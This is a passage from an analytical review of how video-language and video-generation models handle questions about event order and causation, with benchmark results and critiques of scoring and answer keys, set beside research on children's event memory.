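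Enabling and arbitrary sequences both have a definite order, so memory for order alone can't explain the difference. But the children may not have remembered the order of the enabling sequences any better. A child who remembers the ball, the cups and the rattling noise can work out that the ball has to go in before the lid goes on, but can't work out the order of an arbitrary sequence this way.

Children also seem to notice from an early age whether a story is coherent. *The Development of Temporal Memory for Complex Events* cites evidence that infants can tell structured material from scrambled material by 18 months, and that children as young as three can recognise causal relations between still pictures. The scrambling result doesn't show which kind of structure infants notice, because shuffling a story disrupts both its order and its causal links.

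Tillman, Tulagan and Sullivan, in *Children's spontaneous inferences about time and causality in narrative*, told two-event stories to children aged three to seven, then unexpectedly asked the children to retell them. The children were more likely to change a story if it presented the events out of chronological order, or if its causal relations conflicted with what they knew about the world. How they changed it depended partly on words such as "before" and "because" and where those words came in the sentence.

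## Questions about order and questions about cause put to video models

A toddler who copies a series of toy actions in the right order may have worked the order out instead of remembering it. Similarly, a video model that puts events in the right order may have detected that order in the video, inferred it from the causes, or relied on the usual order of such events.

### Putting shuffled clips in order

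*VCRBench* (Sarkar and Etemad, 2025) tests whether models can put the steps of an everyday procedure, such as grilling steak, back in order. Sarkar and Etemad took instructional videos from YouTube, cut out the main steps and dropped irrelevant material, such as a presenter talking. They then shuffled the clips, numbered them and joined them into a single video with blank frames in between. Given the name of the procedure, the model must list the clip numbers in the correct order. In the lemonade example, the answer is 1, 5, 4, 3, 2, where the clips show someone cutting the lemon, squeezing it, pouring the juice and some water into a pitcher, stirring, and filling a glass.

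The test has 365 videos with three to seven steps each. A model's accuracy is the share of videos for which it gets the whole order right. Its step accuracy is the share of clips it puts in the right position. The models in the table came out in 2024 or early 2025.

| Who or what answered | Accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96.4% | 98.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 58.0% | 67.7% |
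| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48.2% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 29.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 29.0% | 44.0% |
| Random guessing | 7.8% | 24.1% |

Step accuracy can be harsh on a single misplaced clip. A model that puts cutting the lemon last but gets the other four clips in the right sequence answers 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. Six of the ten pairs are in the right order, but no clip is in the right position, so the step accuracy is zero.

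Fifteen of the 18 open models scored below random guessing, probably because several of them just listed the clips in ascending order from Clip 1, rather than because they had the causes backwards. Sarkar and Etemad shuffle the clips so that ascending order is never correct, and that answer always scores zero.

The best models are clearly better than chance at putting steps in order. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking put all the steps in the right order in 29.2% of the seven-step procedures, while a random guess would succeed about once in 5,000 tries.

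### What a correct order proves

One of Sarkar and Etemad's experiments suggests that models can do much of the task from prior knowledge of how activities such as making lemonade usually go, although the paper presents it as a test of causal reasoning. They had Qwen2.5-VL-72B describe each clip in a sentence and then order the descriptions without seeing the video again. Its accuracy rose from 29.0% to 49.9%, and to 54.2% when it described the clips one at a time. Adding the video to the descriptions at the ordering stage didn't help. Accuracy fell from 49.9% to 46.6%, though that difference is only about 12 videos and may be noise.

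Some of this remembered knowledge is causal, since lemonade has to be there before anyone can stir it. But a model could also learn from the order of steps in recipes that stirring comes after pouring, without learning why. Videos of people departing from the routine would help show whether a model uses the video. For example, if a cook seasons a steak after grilling it, a model that relies on the usual recipe will get the order wrong.

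In the same experiments, the model also sorted the descriptions by comparing two at a time and judging the causal relation between them. This lowered accuracy slightly, from 54.2% to 51.0% in the better setup. Sarkar and Etemad suggest that the model needs to see all the steps together. Another possible reason is that sorting by pairs suits temporal order better than cause, since it requires an answer for every pair compared and some steps have no causal relation to each other.

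Models can also order clips by how similar they look. *Can you SPLICE it together?* (2025), another test with shuffled clips, reports that models often placed a video's first and last clips next to each other because they looked alike, as when someone opens a door at the start and closes it at the end. Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental, a model from late 2024, scored 68.37% on videos of people making something and 32.11% on videos of people changing or replacing something. The paper presents this gap as a sign that models are better at causal reasoning than at using context. But appearance alone could explain the gap, because an object that someone is making looks more finished in each clip, whereas a lamp with a new bulb looks much as it did before.

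*ChronoVision* (2026) gives a model the first frame of a video and six shuffled later images to put in order. The paper claims that this task requires an understanding of causal relationships, but if the change is gradual, a model could start from the first frame and keep choosing the image most like the last one.

Some steps can also happen in more than one order, just as the phone in the kitchen clip could ring at any of five points. Sarkar and Etemad reduce this problem by merging neighbouring steps that don't depend on each other, and people score nearly perfectly, so few ambiguous cases probably remain. One of their published examples still looks doubtful. In the answer marked correct for a video about building shelves, the builder joins the pieces before sanding them. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking put the sanding first, which is also a sensible way to build a shelf. It also misread a different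 clip, so its answer was wrong anyway, but the scoring would have rejected it for the sanding alone.

In artificial videos, models can't rely on familiar routines to guess the order of events. *Video-MME-Logical* (Kwan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses computer-generated scenes and asks about the order of events such as symbols appearing or objects changing. In results from June 2026, GPT-5.4 scored between 32% and 38%, depending on the difficulty, Gemini 3.1 Pro between 32.5% and 38.5%, and people between 93.5% and 99%. Both models are much newer than those Sarkar and Etemad tested, but they still did badly when they had to get the order from the video. The two studies' scores aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differ in more than familiarity.

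### Matched videos about timing and cause

A fairer comparison would ask the same models similar questions about order and about cause. Li and colleagues come close in *TimeBlind*, which pairs videos with the same objects and background. Each pair belongs to one of 11 categories. One covers relations between time intervals, such as whether a person picks up a book and a cup at the same moment or one shortly after the other. Another covers causal links, such as whether the first or the second press of a switch turned off a light.

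The table shows the share of pairs for which a model got all four answers right. Guessing would score 6.3%. All four models are from 2025.

| Model | Time intervals | Causal links |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.4% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5 | 49.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.3% | 7.5% |
| Molmo2-8B | 20.4% | 15.0% |

People scored 98.2% on the whole test. Which category is harder varies by model. The percentages are consistent with 108 pairs on intervals and 40 on causal links, so the causal scores are rough. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 75 of 108 pairs on intervals to 15 of 40 on causal links, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. But GPT-5 did equally well on both, and it beat Gemini 3 Pro on causal links by five pairs.

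A bigger problem is that the light example can be read as a question about order. In one video the person presses, the light goes off, and the person presses again. In the other, the light goes off after the second press. A model that always names the event just before the effect would get both videos right, even though the same rule wrongly picks the phone as the cause of the overflowing sink. This is hard to avoid because the two videos in a pair are supposed to differ only in their timing. Another way to test the causal link is to ask a counterfactual question, such as whether the light would have gone off without the press.

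A model may also get a question in the causal category wrong because it did not detect the press. Li and colleagues sampled one frame per second in these tests, and a press can last less than a second. GPT-5 scored lower on the properties of single events, such as speed and force (32.4%), than on relations between events (48.4%). Relating events is therefore not the only difficulty for these models, and may not be the main one.

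Newer models' scores on this test are not broken down by question type. *WeMM-Video* (November 2026), which introduced a family of open models, lists 80.6% for Seed2.0-Mini, 78.0% for its own largest model and 77.9% for Gemini 3 Flash. These figures appear to be accuracy on single questions, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-5 scored 77.3% on that measure, but 46.3% when it had to get all four answers right. So several newer models, some of them small, are about level with the leaders of 2025, but these totals can't show whether they improved on questions about order, cause or neither.

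### Timelines and causes in suspense films

*Video-Holmes* (Cheng, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses 270 suspense films of one to five minutes. People wrote detailed notes on each film, and a language model turned the notes into 1,837 questions of seven types. "Timeline Analysis" questions require a model to reconstruct the order of the story, and "Temporal Causal Inference" questions require it to work out how one event led to another, often using clues from different scenes.

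| Model | Timeline | Causal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 53.0% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (early 2025) | 51.0% | 43.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B (2025) | 51.0% | 31.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 39.5% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 30.0% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 26.0% | 34.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (early 2025) | 20.5% | 23.1% |

Ten of the 16 models in the full results did better on timeline questions than on causal questions, and the other six did better on causal questions. This is some evidence that causal questions were harder for many of the models, but the two sets of questions concern different events and may not be equally difficult. A direct comparison would ask about both the order of two events and the causal link between them.

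Comparing the two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash is more informative, because both answered the same questions. The thinking version, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 30.5 points higher on timelines and 20.0 points higher on causes. Reasoning about what must have come first seems to help a great deal in reconstructing a timeline. If so, a timeline score partly measures causal knowledge, which people may also use to work out the chronology of *Memento*.

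Cheng and colleagues also had a language model compare the models' written reasoning with an explanation of the correct answer. It attributed 73% of GPT-4o's wrong answers to bad reasoning, such as connecting the wrong clues, 24% to overlooking something important, and only 2% to misperceiving what was on screen. The short clips of *TimeBlind* are quite different, because a model can fail on them by missing a single movement. But a model's written reasoning may leave out things that it did perceive, so overlooking a clue is probably hard to distinguish from misusing it.

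### Why a causal question can be easier

In *From Vision to Language* (Testa, Wong and colleagues, 2026), causal questions were easier for models than temporal ones. The test shows a model one of 100 everyday videos with two descriptions in Italian, and the model has to choose the correct description. One causal pair differs in whether a girl is upset because of a cockroach or a loud noise. One temporal pair differs in whether she hands someone a pizza right after cutting it or before cutting it. There are 1,600 pairs of each kind, and guessing gives 50% accuracy.

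Testa and colleagues tested two small models from 2024 and early 2025. They scored the models in two ways, by asking the model to answer A or B and by calculating which full description it assigned the higher probability. They repeated the probability calculation without the video.

| Model and type of pair | Answers A or B | Full description | Full description, no video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, causal | 84% | 81% | 62% |
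| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, temporal | 77% | 43% | 39% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, causal | 83% | 81% | 66% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, temporal | 73% | 44% | 38% |

The gap between causal and temporal accuracy is 7 to 10 points when the models choose a letter and 37 to 38 points when they are scored on which full description they prefer. The lower temporal scores are below chance, in large part because of the word "while". The correct description uses it in 523 of the temporal pairs, and with the full video the models preferred that description only 13% and 17% of the time. Without those pairs, their temporal accuracy would be about 58% and 57%, which is above chance but still far below their causal accuracy.

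Testa and colleagues propose that the rest of the gap exists because common knowledge and a single relevant frame are often enough to identify a cause. For example, a model that knows cockroaches upset people needs only one frame with a cockroach in it to identify why someone is upset. But no single frame shows whether the girl cut the pizza before she handed it over, so the model has to keep track of events across frames to answer a question about their order.

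Testa and colleagues also examined how information from the video reaches the model's answer. In a language model, *attention* lets each word draw on information from the frames. They blocked this flow for chosen parts of the prompt. Blocking it for the instruction, "Choose the correct description", generally made little difference. When they blocked it for all of the user's text, including both descriptions, causal accuracy fell by 15.5 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 12.6 for LLaVA-OneVision. Temporal accuracy fell by 5.1 and 10.6 points, but it was lower to begin with and so had less room to drop.

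Nouns, such as "cockroach", depended heavily on the video in all types of pairs, while verbs depended on it more in temporal pairs than in the others. This fits the proposal, because recognising a thing is often enough for a causal pair, while a temporal pair requires recognising actions. Errors on temporal pairs also developed differently, with the models giving the correct description the higher probability through most of the layers and the wrong one overtaking it only near the end. The models may therefore have had some of the right information before a preference for certain wording overrode it, though these readings from intermediate layers are indirect evidence.

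The proposal is plausible, but the scores without video support only part of it. Using common knowledge alone, the models scored 62% and 66% on causal pairs, and adding the video raised those scores by 19 and 15 points. No one has yet tested whether one frame would provide the same gain. A single frame usually isn't enough on video benchmarks. When Song and colleagues replaced the video with one frame, the score came close to the full-video score on only 8 of 78 benchmarks. When they used written captions of 32 frames instead, it came close on 23.

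If the proposal is right, a high causal score can be weak evidence that a model understands causes. A model can choose between a cockroach and a loud noise by checking whether there is a cockroach in the scene, without working out whether it upset the girl. The question would be harder if both were in the video and only one upset her. Weng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *What's Missing in Vision-Language Models?*, found the same weakness in VCR, an older test with still images. In a sample of 100 questions, people could answer 46% just by recognising objects and activities. For a question about why a person is holding a rope, a model can reject one answer because it mentions train tracks and there are none in the picture.

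It would also make sense that causes were harder for many models in suspense films. Common knowledge helps when events unfold as usual, but a suspense film often depends on a cause that the viewer doesn't expect.

### Exchanging cause and effect

Weng and colleagues tried to remove such shortcuts by keeping the events the same and reversing only the causal direction. In one caption for a picture of a woman in the rain, the rain caused her to hold an umbrella, and in the other, her umbrella caused the rain. They built 1,947 items from one set of images and 3,511 from another, with 12 pairs of captions for each image, each pair using a different expression such as "because", "is due to" or "leads to".

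People chose the right caption 99% of the time on the first set and 98% on the second. Most models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. LLaVA 1.6, a small model from 2024, did best on the first set, with 58.1%. Qwen3-VL-8B, the newest model, from 2025, did worst, with 42.0%. In a control test, the models that score how well an image and a caption match were good at recognising the objects and activities in the same pictures, so poor recognition doesn't explain their errors in choosing captions.

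But this test can't show whether models see causes in pictures. A still image shows the rain and the umbrella at the same moment, and most people could answer without it because they already know that umbrellas don't cause rain. Weng and colleagues also tested Vicuna 1.5, a language model that gets no image, and took its 50.9% score as evidence that text alone isn't enough. More likely, Vicuna, an old and small model, couldn't use knowledge that would be enough for any human reader.

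The models may have been responding to sentence structure. Seven of the 12 expressions put the effect first ("the umbrella is due to the rain") and five put the cause first ("the rain leads to the umbrella"). Without knowing anything about causes, a model that always preferred the caption with the effect first would score 7/12, or 58.3%, and one that always preferred the cause first would score 5/12, or 41.7%. Those figures are close to the best and worst scores. This could be a coincidence, but Weng and colleagues found such preferences in other models. CLIP and its relatives, which match images to captions, did better when the effect came first, and another model, FLAVA, did better on the first set when the cause came first.

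Weng and colleagues blame the training data. They found explicit causal wording in only 0.08% of the captions in LAION-400M, a large collection of images paired with text, and in 0.01% of those in another popular set. Extra training on captions with the causal direction reversed improved a version of CLIP, including on the set of images it hadn't trained on. This suggests that unfamiliar language is at least part of the problem, but it doesn't show that the model learned to find causes in an image.

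### Playing the video backwards

Reversing a video changes the direction of events without using any words. Some tests ask video-language models about this direction. *Tracing the Arrow of Time* (2026), for example, asks whether a clip fits forward motion in the real world or backward playback. In *YoCausal*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) use reversal to test models that generate videos, and try to separate the models' sense of cause from their sense of time.

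Their method doesn't ask the generator to produce anything. The models they test are *diffusion models*, which learn to make videos by removing random noise. Given a noisy video, such a model predicts what the noise was, and its error tends to be smaller for videos that it treats as likely. Xie and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Take a real clip of three to five seconds and make a reversed copy.
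2. Add exactly the same noise to both versions, at ten different stages of the noising process.
3. Count the clip as a success if the average error is smaller for the forward version.
4. Calculate the share of successes, which they call the Reverse Surprise Index (RSI). A model that can't tell the two directions apart should score about 50%.
5. Have Gemini 3 Pro sort the clips into those with a visible cause and effect, such as a hammer shattering a vase, and those without, such as a car cruising along a road.
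6. Subtract the RSI for the second group from the RSI for the first, which gives the Causality Cognition Index (CCI).

The subtraction follows an experiment by Alan Leslie and Stephanie Keeble, in which infants were more surprised by the reversal of a causal event than of a non-causal one. A generator that has learned only how things usually move should do equally well on causal and non-causal clips, while one that has also learned about causes should do better on the causal clips.

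The table shows five of the 13 open generators that Xie and colleagues tested on 1,232 clips. A score in the first column doesn't have to lie between those in the next two, because of how the scores are averaged over four sources of clips.

| Who or what judged | RSI, all clips | RSI, causal | RSI, other | CCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 79.1% | 85.1% | 76.4% | 8.7 |
| LTX-Video-2B (April 2025) | 58.9% | 58.0% | 58.2% | −0.2 |
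| Wan2.2-A14B (July 2025) | 54.2% | 55.7% | 50.2% | 5.5 |
| Wan2.1-14B (March 2025) | 53.2% | 54.8% | 48.9% | 5.9 |
| HunyuanVideo (December 2024) | 52.1% | 51.2% | 51.4% | −0.3 |
| Wan2.1-1.3B (March 2025) | 45.5% | 46.9% | 41.6% | 5.4 |

LTX-Video-2B had the highest RSI of any generator but did no better on causal clips than on others. Xie and colleagues conclude that detecting the direction of time isn't the same as understanding causes. That is reasonable, but a positive CCI is also weak evidence of causal understanding. Wan2.1-1.3B has a CCI of 5.4 because it was wrong less often on causal clips than on the rest, yet it still assigned a higher likelihood to the reversed version of most causal clips. Xie and colleagues accept that a high CCI means little when the RSI is low, and they rank models by both measures.

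Even the RSI depends on more than time. HunyuanVideo chose the forward version for 86.5% of human-action clips, which is better than people did, but for only 25.8% of general-scene clips. A model that couldn't tell the two directions apart would score about 50% on both. Some property of the clips other than time must be biasing its choices, and that property could also differ between causal and non-causal clips.

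Xie and colleagues checked for one such difference and found that both groups contain almost the same amount of motion. But playing a clip backwards doesn't change the amount of motion, so this check doesn't address the main worry, which is how strange the motion looks in reverse. When the fragments of a vase fly together, for example, a model could rate this as unlikely because such motion is rare in its training data, without connecting the fragments to the hammer.

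They also asked 40 people which of two generated videos showed more plausible causes and effects. The ranking of the generators based on these answers agreed fairly well with their own (a rank correlation of 0.67), but their own ranking agreed about equally well with the models' parameter counts (0.66). Larger models may simply make better videos in many ways, including how plausible the causes and effects look.

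Reversing a clip also does not always break its causal links. If someone pushes a door open, the reversed clip shows them pulling it shut, which is an equally good example of cause and effect.

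## Testing necessity in video models: counterfactual questions and hidden events

Testing whether one event in a video was necessary for a later one requires removing the earlier event. Playing the clip backwards doesn't do this, because it still contains every event. Researchers can either ask a model what would have happened without the earlier event, or hide that event from the model and measure whether the later one becomes harder to predict.

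The answer to a counterfactual question is not in the video. The kitchen clip shows the man slipping on the water, but not what would have happened if he had turned off the tap. The correct answer has to come from another source, and what a model's score means depends heavily on that source.

### Collisions that a computer can run again

Simulation solves this problem most cleanly. Yi, Gan and colleagues (2019) used a physics engine to make the 20,000 five-second videos in *CLEVRER*, which show cubes, spheres and cylinders colliding on a tabletop. Because a program produced the motion, it can carry out the counterfactual test literally by removing one object, rerunning the scene with the same physics and starting positions, and recording which collisions still happen.

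The videos come with more than 300,000 questions of four types:

- Descriptive questions concern what the video shows, such as how many metal objects are moving when it ends.
- Explanatory questions ask which objects or events were responsible for a collision.
- Predictive questions ask what happens next. The simulation runs for two seconds longer than the video, so the answer is known.
- Counterfactual questions ask which events would happen without a particular object.

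The explanatory and counterfactual questions use different ideas of a cause. Yi and colleagues draw a causal link when one event comes right before another on the same object, and they count every ancestor of an event as responsible for it, which makes responsibility transitive by definition. If a sphere brushes a cube and the cube then hits a cylinder, the first collision counts as responsible for the second, even if the cube would still hit the cylinder in a rerun without the sphere.

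The table shows early results for MAC, a neural network adapted for video, and NS-DR, a system Yi and colleagues built to predict the objects' motion explicitly.

| Method | Descriptive | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NS-DR | 88.1% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 42.2% |
| MAC, with object labels | 86.4% | 22.3% | 42.9% | 25.1% |
| Random guessing | 29.2% | 8.1% | 25.5% | 10.3% |

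The scoring method exaggerates the gap between descriptive and counterfactual scores. A descriptive question needs a one-word answer, while a counterfactual question has up to four options, and the model must get all of them right for the question to be scored as correct. Still, MAC could describe the videos well but got only 63.5% of individual counterfactual options right, where guessing gives 50%.

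A year later, the model in *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* (2020) reached 75% on the counterfactual questions. The same paper showed that this figure is weak evidence of counterfactual reasoning. In about 47% of the questions, the removed object never hit anything, so removing it changes nothing. Of the rest, about 45% have the same answer whether or not the object is there. A model that ignored the word "without" and reported what happened in the video would therefore get roughly 71% right (47% plus 45% of the remaining 53%). Only the other 29% require working out what would change without the object, so the paper tested its model on those separately.

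Later work made the questions more varied. *CRAFT* (Ates, Atesoglu and colleagues, 2020) added simulated scenes with questions that distinguish causing, enabling and preventing, whereas *CLEVRER* has only "responsible for". Others have tried to find out why models fail. A model may answer wrongly because it missed a collision, or because it saw the collision but wrongly predicted what would follow. *Reasoning is All You Need for Video Generalization* (2025) splits counterfactual questions into smaller ones and reports that models that do well on the smaller questions also tend to do well on the original ones. This is consistent with many errors starting in the smaller questions, but a generally better model would do better on both anyway. *Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning* (2026) pairs more than 3,000 questions with causal graphs drawn by experts, and compares the model's written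 reasoning with the graph.

### Real videos and the agreement of viewers

Nobody can rerun a real kitchen. Foss, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *CausalVQA*, relied on people's judgement instead. They took first-person videos of activities such as basketball, climbing and cooking, and built the test as follows:

1. Annotators watched the videos and wrote questions with their answers.
2. AI models added four wrong options to each question and produced a second version with reworded, reshuffled options.
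3. Foss and colleagues removed every question for which a text-only model, Llama 3.1-70B, got both versions right. This cut about 39% of the questions.
4. Two reviewers checked each version for errors, which led to the removal of another 53%.
5. Fifteen new people answered each version. A question survived only if their most common answer was the official one, which eliminated a further 14%.

The correct answer to a "what if?" question is therefore the one that the annotator wrote and the largest group of viewers also chose. On the hardest questions, that group could be as small as 37% of viewers. This method is sensible for everyday physics, since people know what happens when someone lets go of a ball. It would fail where viewers overlook a backup cause, such as the second child with a snowball.

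Only 89 of the 793 questions in the final test are counterfactual. Models get credit for a question only if they answer both versions correctly.

| Questions | Number | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual, easy for people | 28 | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| Counterfactual, medium | 34 | 77% | 35% | 44% |
| Counterfactual, hard | 27 | 59% | 30% | 33% |
| All counterfactual | 89 | 77% | 49% | 47% |
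| All descriptive | 288 | 91% | 76% | 65% |

The two models' scores on the counterfactual set differ by only two questions, too few to rank them. Part of the gap between the models and people may come from the scoring. No person saw both versions of a question, while requiring the models to answer both correctly lowered their scores by 10–12%. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, they received only ten frames per clip, and Gemini ran with its reasoning turned off. Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* keeps the answers private, so newer models can be tested on the same questions without having been trained on the answers.

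A bigger worry is that a counterfactual question may not require causal reasoning. One published example is whether another ball would be available if the player's ball got away. To answer it, a model only has to notice a second ball in the gym, not work out what any event caused. Foss and colleagues also acknowledge that a strong model or a person can answer a number of the questions from a single frame.

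### Answers read off a graph

In *DMC-CF*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) devised a way to generate new questions because they were concerned that a fixed set may have appeared in models' training data. People annotated 1,614 short real videos and wrote 5,317 counterfactual questions about them. An AI model then turned each video's annotations into a causal graph containing conditions, intermediate results and a final result. The system changed conditions in these graphs to produce about 10,000 more questions.

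In one of their examples, a block slides along a rough board, slows down and stops. The table applies their four kinds of question to this example, and for each one the model has to say whether the block would slide off the end.

| Kind of question | What the model should assume | Official answer |
|---|---|---|
| One change | The board is perfectly smooth | Yes |
| No real change | The board is long, as it is in the video | No |
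| One change plus a known fact | The board is smooth and the block starts off moving | Yes |
| Two changes | The board is smooth and the block never starts moving | No |

To write a question of the last kind, the system looks for a path in the graph from a condition through an intermediate result to a final one. It changes the condition so that the intermediate result doesn't happen, then assumes that the final result doesn't happen either. This works for the block but not for the barn that both lightning and a cigarette set on fire. Removing the cigarette breaks one path, so the system would conclude that the barn doesn't burn, but lightning would still set it on fire. Zhang and colleagues chose videos with simple, obvious causes, so such cases may be rare, but they did not check for them.

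Their results are easier to interpret as the share of questions each model answered "yes", calculated from its accuracy on each kind of question. A model that understood the questions would answer "yes" often in the first and third columns and rarely in the second and fourth.

| Model | One change (should be yes) | No real change (should be no) | Change plus fact (should be yes) | Two changes (should be no) |
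|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 12% | 74% | 47% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 84% | 20% | 71% | 61% |
| Claude 4 | 73% | 15% | 70% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60% | 9% | 61% | 51% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 43% | 8% | 29% | 32% |

All five models separate the first two kinds of question well. On the last two, only Gemini's answers depend much on which answer is correct, and Qwen3-VL Instruct said "yes" slightly more often when the correct answer was "no" than when it was "yes". Qwen3-VL Instruct still has the highest accuracy on both kinds whose correct answer is "no", because it says "no" to most questions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it says "no" whenever a question conflicts with the video.

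The results don't establish that models can imagine one change but not two, because only the two-change questions have official answers that depend on the rule about broken paths. Human reviewers rated 50 of these questions on how much they depended on the video (3.2 out of 5) and how free they were of invented content (4.1 out of 5), but not on whether the official answers were right. Some of the models' apparent errors could therefore be errors in the answer key. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4 also received only one frame every two seconds, or four or five frames of an average clip, while the other models received the video file.

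In *Distilling Counterfactual Reasoning from Language to Vision*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) also take the answers for a benchmark called CounterVQA from graphs. In one example, a cook opens a drawer, takes out a bowl and puts a cucumber in it. The official answer is that if the cook had not opened the drawer, the cucumber would not have gone into the bowl. That's true of this particular bowl, but a cook with another bowl on the counter would probably have used that one instead.

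Language models generated these graphs, and about 90% of the links agree with human judgement. If the errors are independent, both links in a two-link chain are right 81% of the time, and all the links in a three-link chain are right 73% of the time. The tested models did much worse on questions about longer chains than on simple ones, but the answer key is probably also less accurate for longer chains.

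### Hiding an event and predicting what follows

Hiding an event avoids the need to know what would have happened in a scene that was never filmed. If the running tap mattered to the overflow, someone who missed the tap should find the overflow harder to predict. *MECD* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that applies this idea to video, and *MECD+* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended it.

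Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger, comes from the study of time series such as stock prices. One series *Granger-causes* another if adding its past values to the rest of the available data improves forecasts of the second series.

For video, the input is a list of events e₁ to e_N in chronological order, each with a clip and a one-sentence caption. A neural network called VGCM decides whether each earlier event e_k is causally related to the last event:

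1. It predicts the last event from all the earlier ones: O = f(e₁, …, e_{N−1}). The prediction O is a set of numbers that represents the expected event.
2. It blanks out the frames of e_k, replaces the caption with filler and predicts again: O_k = f(all the earlier events except e_k).
3. It compares the two predictions with each other and with O_N, the representation of what really happened.
4. It gives a verdict, r_k = g(O, O_k, O_N), which is 1 for a causal relation and 0 for none.

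A plain Granger test would set r_k to 1 whenever hiding the event made the prediction clearly worse. In VGCM, g is instead a network that learns from human labels. In training, errors on those labels get a weight of 4, errors in predicting the last event's caption get 1, and two other terms get 0.25 and 0.05. VGCM is therefore better described as a classifier that uses the two predictions to imitate human judgements.

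Treating each event in turn as the last one gives a causal graph of the whole video. For the kitchen clip, this would take ten judgments, one for each pair of events. *MECD+* has a faster procedure that produces the whole graph at once, in 0.76 seconds per video, down from 3.39. However, this procedure no longer hides the event it is supposed to predict, so it is doubtful that it still tests prediction for links between earlier events.

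The first dataset had 1,105 videos and the second has 1,438, of which 299 are for testing. Each video has 4 to 11 events, at least two of them causally related to the last. GPT-4 proposed the labels, then five people revised them and decided the final labels by majority vote. Starting from GPT-4's proposals may have biased the annotators towards them.

### Corrections for confounding and illusory causes

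Hiding an event differs from removing it. In the counterfactual test, removing the running tap also removes the water. When VGCM hides the tap, the clip of the overflowing sink stays in view. Anyone who sees water pouring onto the floor can predict a slip without knowing where the water came from, so the tap seems irrelevant to the slip.

Chen and colleagues call this problem *causality confounding*. Hiding an event can cut off the influence of the event before it, which worked through the hidden one. It also leaves in place the event after it, which still carries the hidden event's influence. They adjust the prediction for both, using the difference D(x) = P(e_N | x) − P(e_N | do(x)) for an event x:

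- F_C = D(e_k) stands for the influence that was lost.
- F_R = D(e_{k+1}) stands for the influence that remained.
- The adjusted prediction is O_k′ = O_k − Dec(F_C) + Dec(F_R), where Dec is the part of the network that produces predictions.

The notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. P(e_N | x) is the probability of the last event given x, and "do" means setting x from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes. Pearl's methods of front-door adjustment and counterfactual inference estimate such quantities from data under stated assumptions. In VGCM, network layers produce these quantities, and one formula multiplies a probability by a difference that could be negative. Causal theory inspired these learned adjustments, but its guarantees don't apply to them.

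Another set of corrections deals with *illusory causality*, which has two forms. The first is mistaking a usual order of events for a causal link. Cooks often add oil before vegetables, but adding the oil doesn't cause them to add the vegetables. To counter this, the system gets a line of reasoning from GPT-4 about how the earlier event might have led to the last. The second form concerns objects. If a dog enters a room and later runs towards the camera, it had to be there in order to run, but Chen and colleagues say that its entrance didn't cause the run. When VGCM hides the entrance, it adds a sentence that lists the objects involved, so that the dog itself doesn't disappear.

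The dog's entrance passes the necessity test. It is an enabling event, like unlocking the bicycle. The psychologists who drew causal networks of stories would have included the link, but here it counts as a mistake. The labels use a narrower idea of cause than necessity, so a model that applied the necessity test perfectly would lose marks.

The corrections raised accuracy from 67.0% to 71.2%. In one check on them, Chen and colleagues compared how much VGCM's internal features changed when it hid a non-causal event and when it hid a causal one. They call the measure a similarity, but their conclusions make sense only if it is a distance. If it is, then without the counterfactual correction, hiding a non-causal event changed the features slightly more than hiding a causal one (a ratio of 1.04 after training), which is the opposite of what the method relies on. With the correction, the ratio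 fell to 0.93.

### Results against people and general models

The table shows how often each model or person correctly judged links to the last event, and the average number of errors in a complete graph.

| Who or what answered | Links to the last event | Errors per graph |
|---|---|---|
| People | 87.2% | 2.05 |
| VGCM (*MECD+* version) | 71.3% | 3.94 |
| VideoChat2, trained on the dataset | 68.6% | 4.68 |
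| GPT-4o, shown a few examples | 65.5% | 4.69 |
| GPT-4, captions only | 64.9% | 4.72 |
| Always answering "not causal" | 57.6% | 5.36 |

Both papers report an average of 12.31 causal relations per graph, but that must be the total number of pairs. Calling every pair non-causal produces 5.36 errors and calling every pair causal produces 6.95, and these add up to 12.31. With 12.31 as the total, VGCM gets about 68% of pairs right and people get about 83%.

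GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored only eight points higher than a rule that never finds a cause. The strongest current models could do much better. Prompting probably matters as well, since GPT-4 scored 59.6% in the first paper and 64.9% in the second on what appears to be the same test. VGCM is much smaller, with 144 million parameters, but it had the advantage of training on more than a thousand labelled videos.

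People who read only the captions scored 83.5%, so a model with a high score could have found the causes in the text rather than in the video.

Chen and colleagues also collected 100 examples that they labeled as having no causal relations. GPT-4o scored 60.4% on these, so it reported a causal link in about 40% of cases, compared with about 24% for VGCM. Chen and colleagues treat this as evidence that GPT-4o hallucinates causes. But in some of the examples, an earlier event was a necessary condition for the later one, and there GPT-4o may have been using the broader idea of a cause.

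The best evidence that the graphs are useful is that they help another model answer questions about the test videos. MiniGPT4-video correctly answered 43.2% of a set of these questions on its own, 49.1% when given causal relations from Gemini Pro, and 62.2% when given those from VGCM.

### Where hiding an event goes wrong

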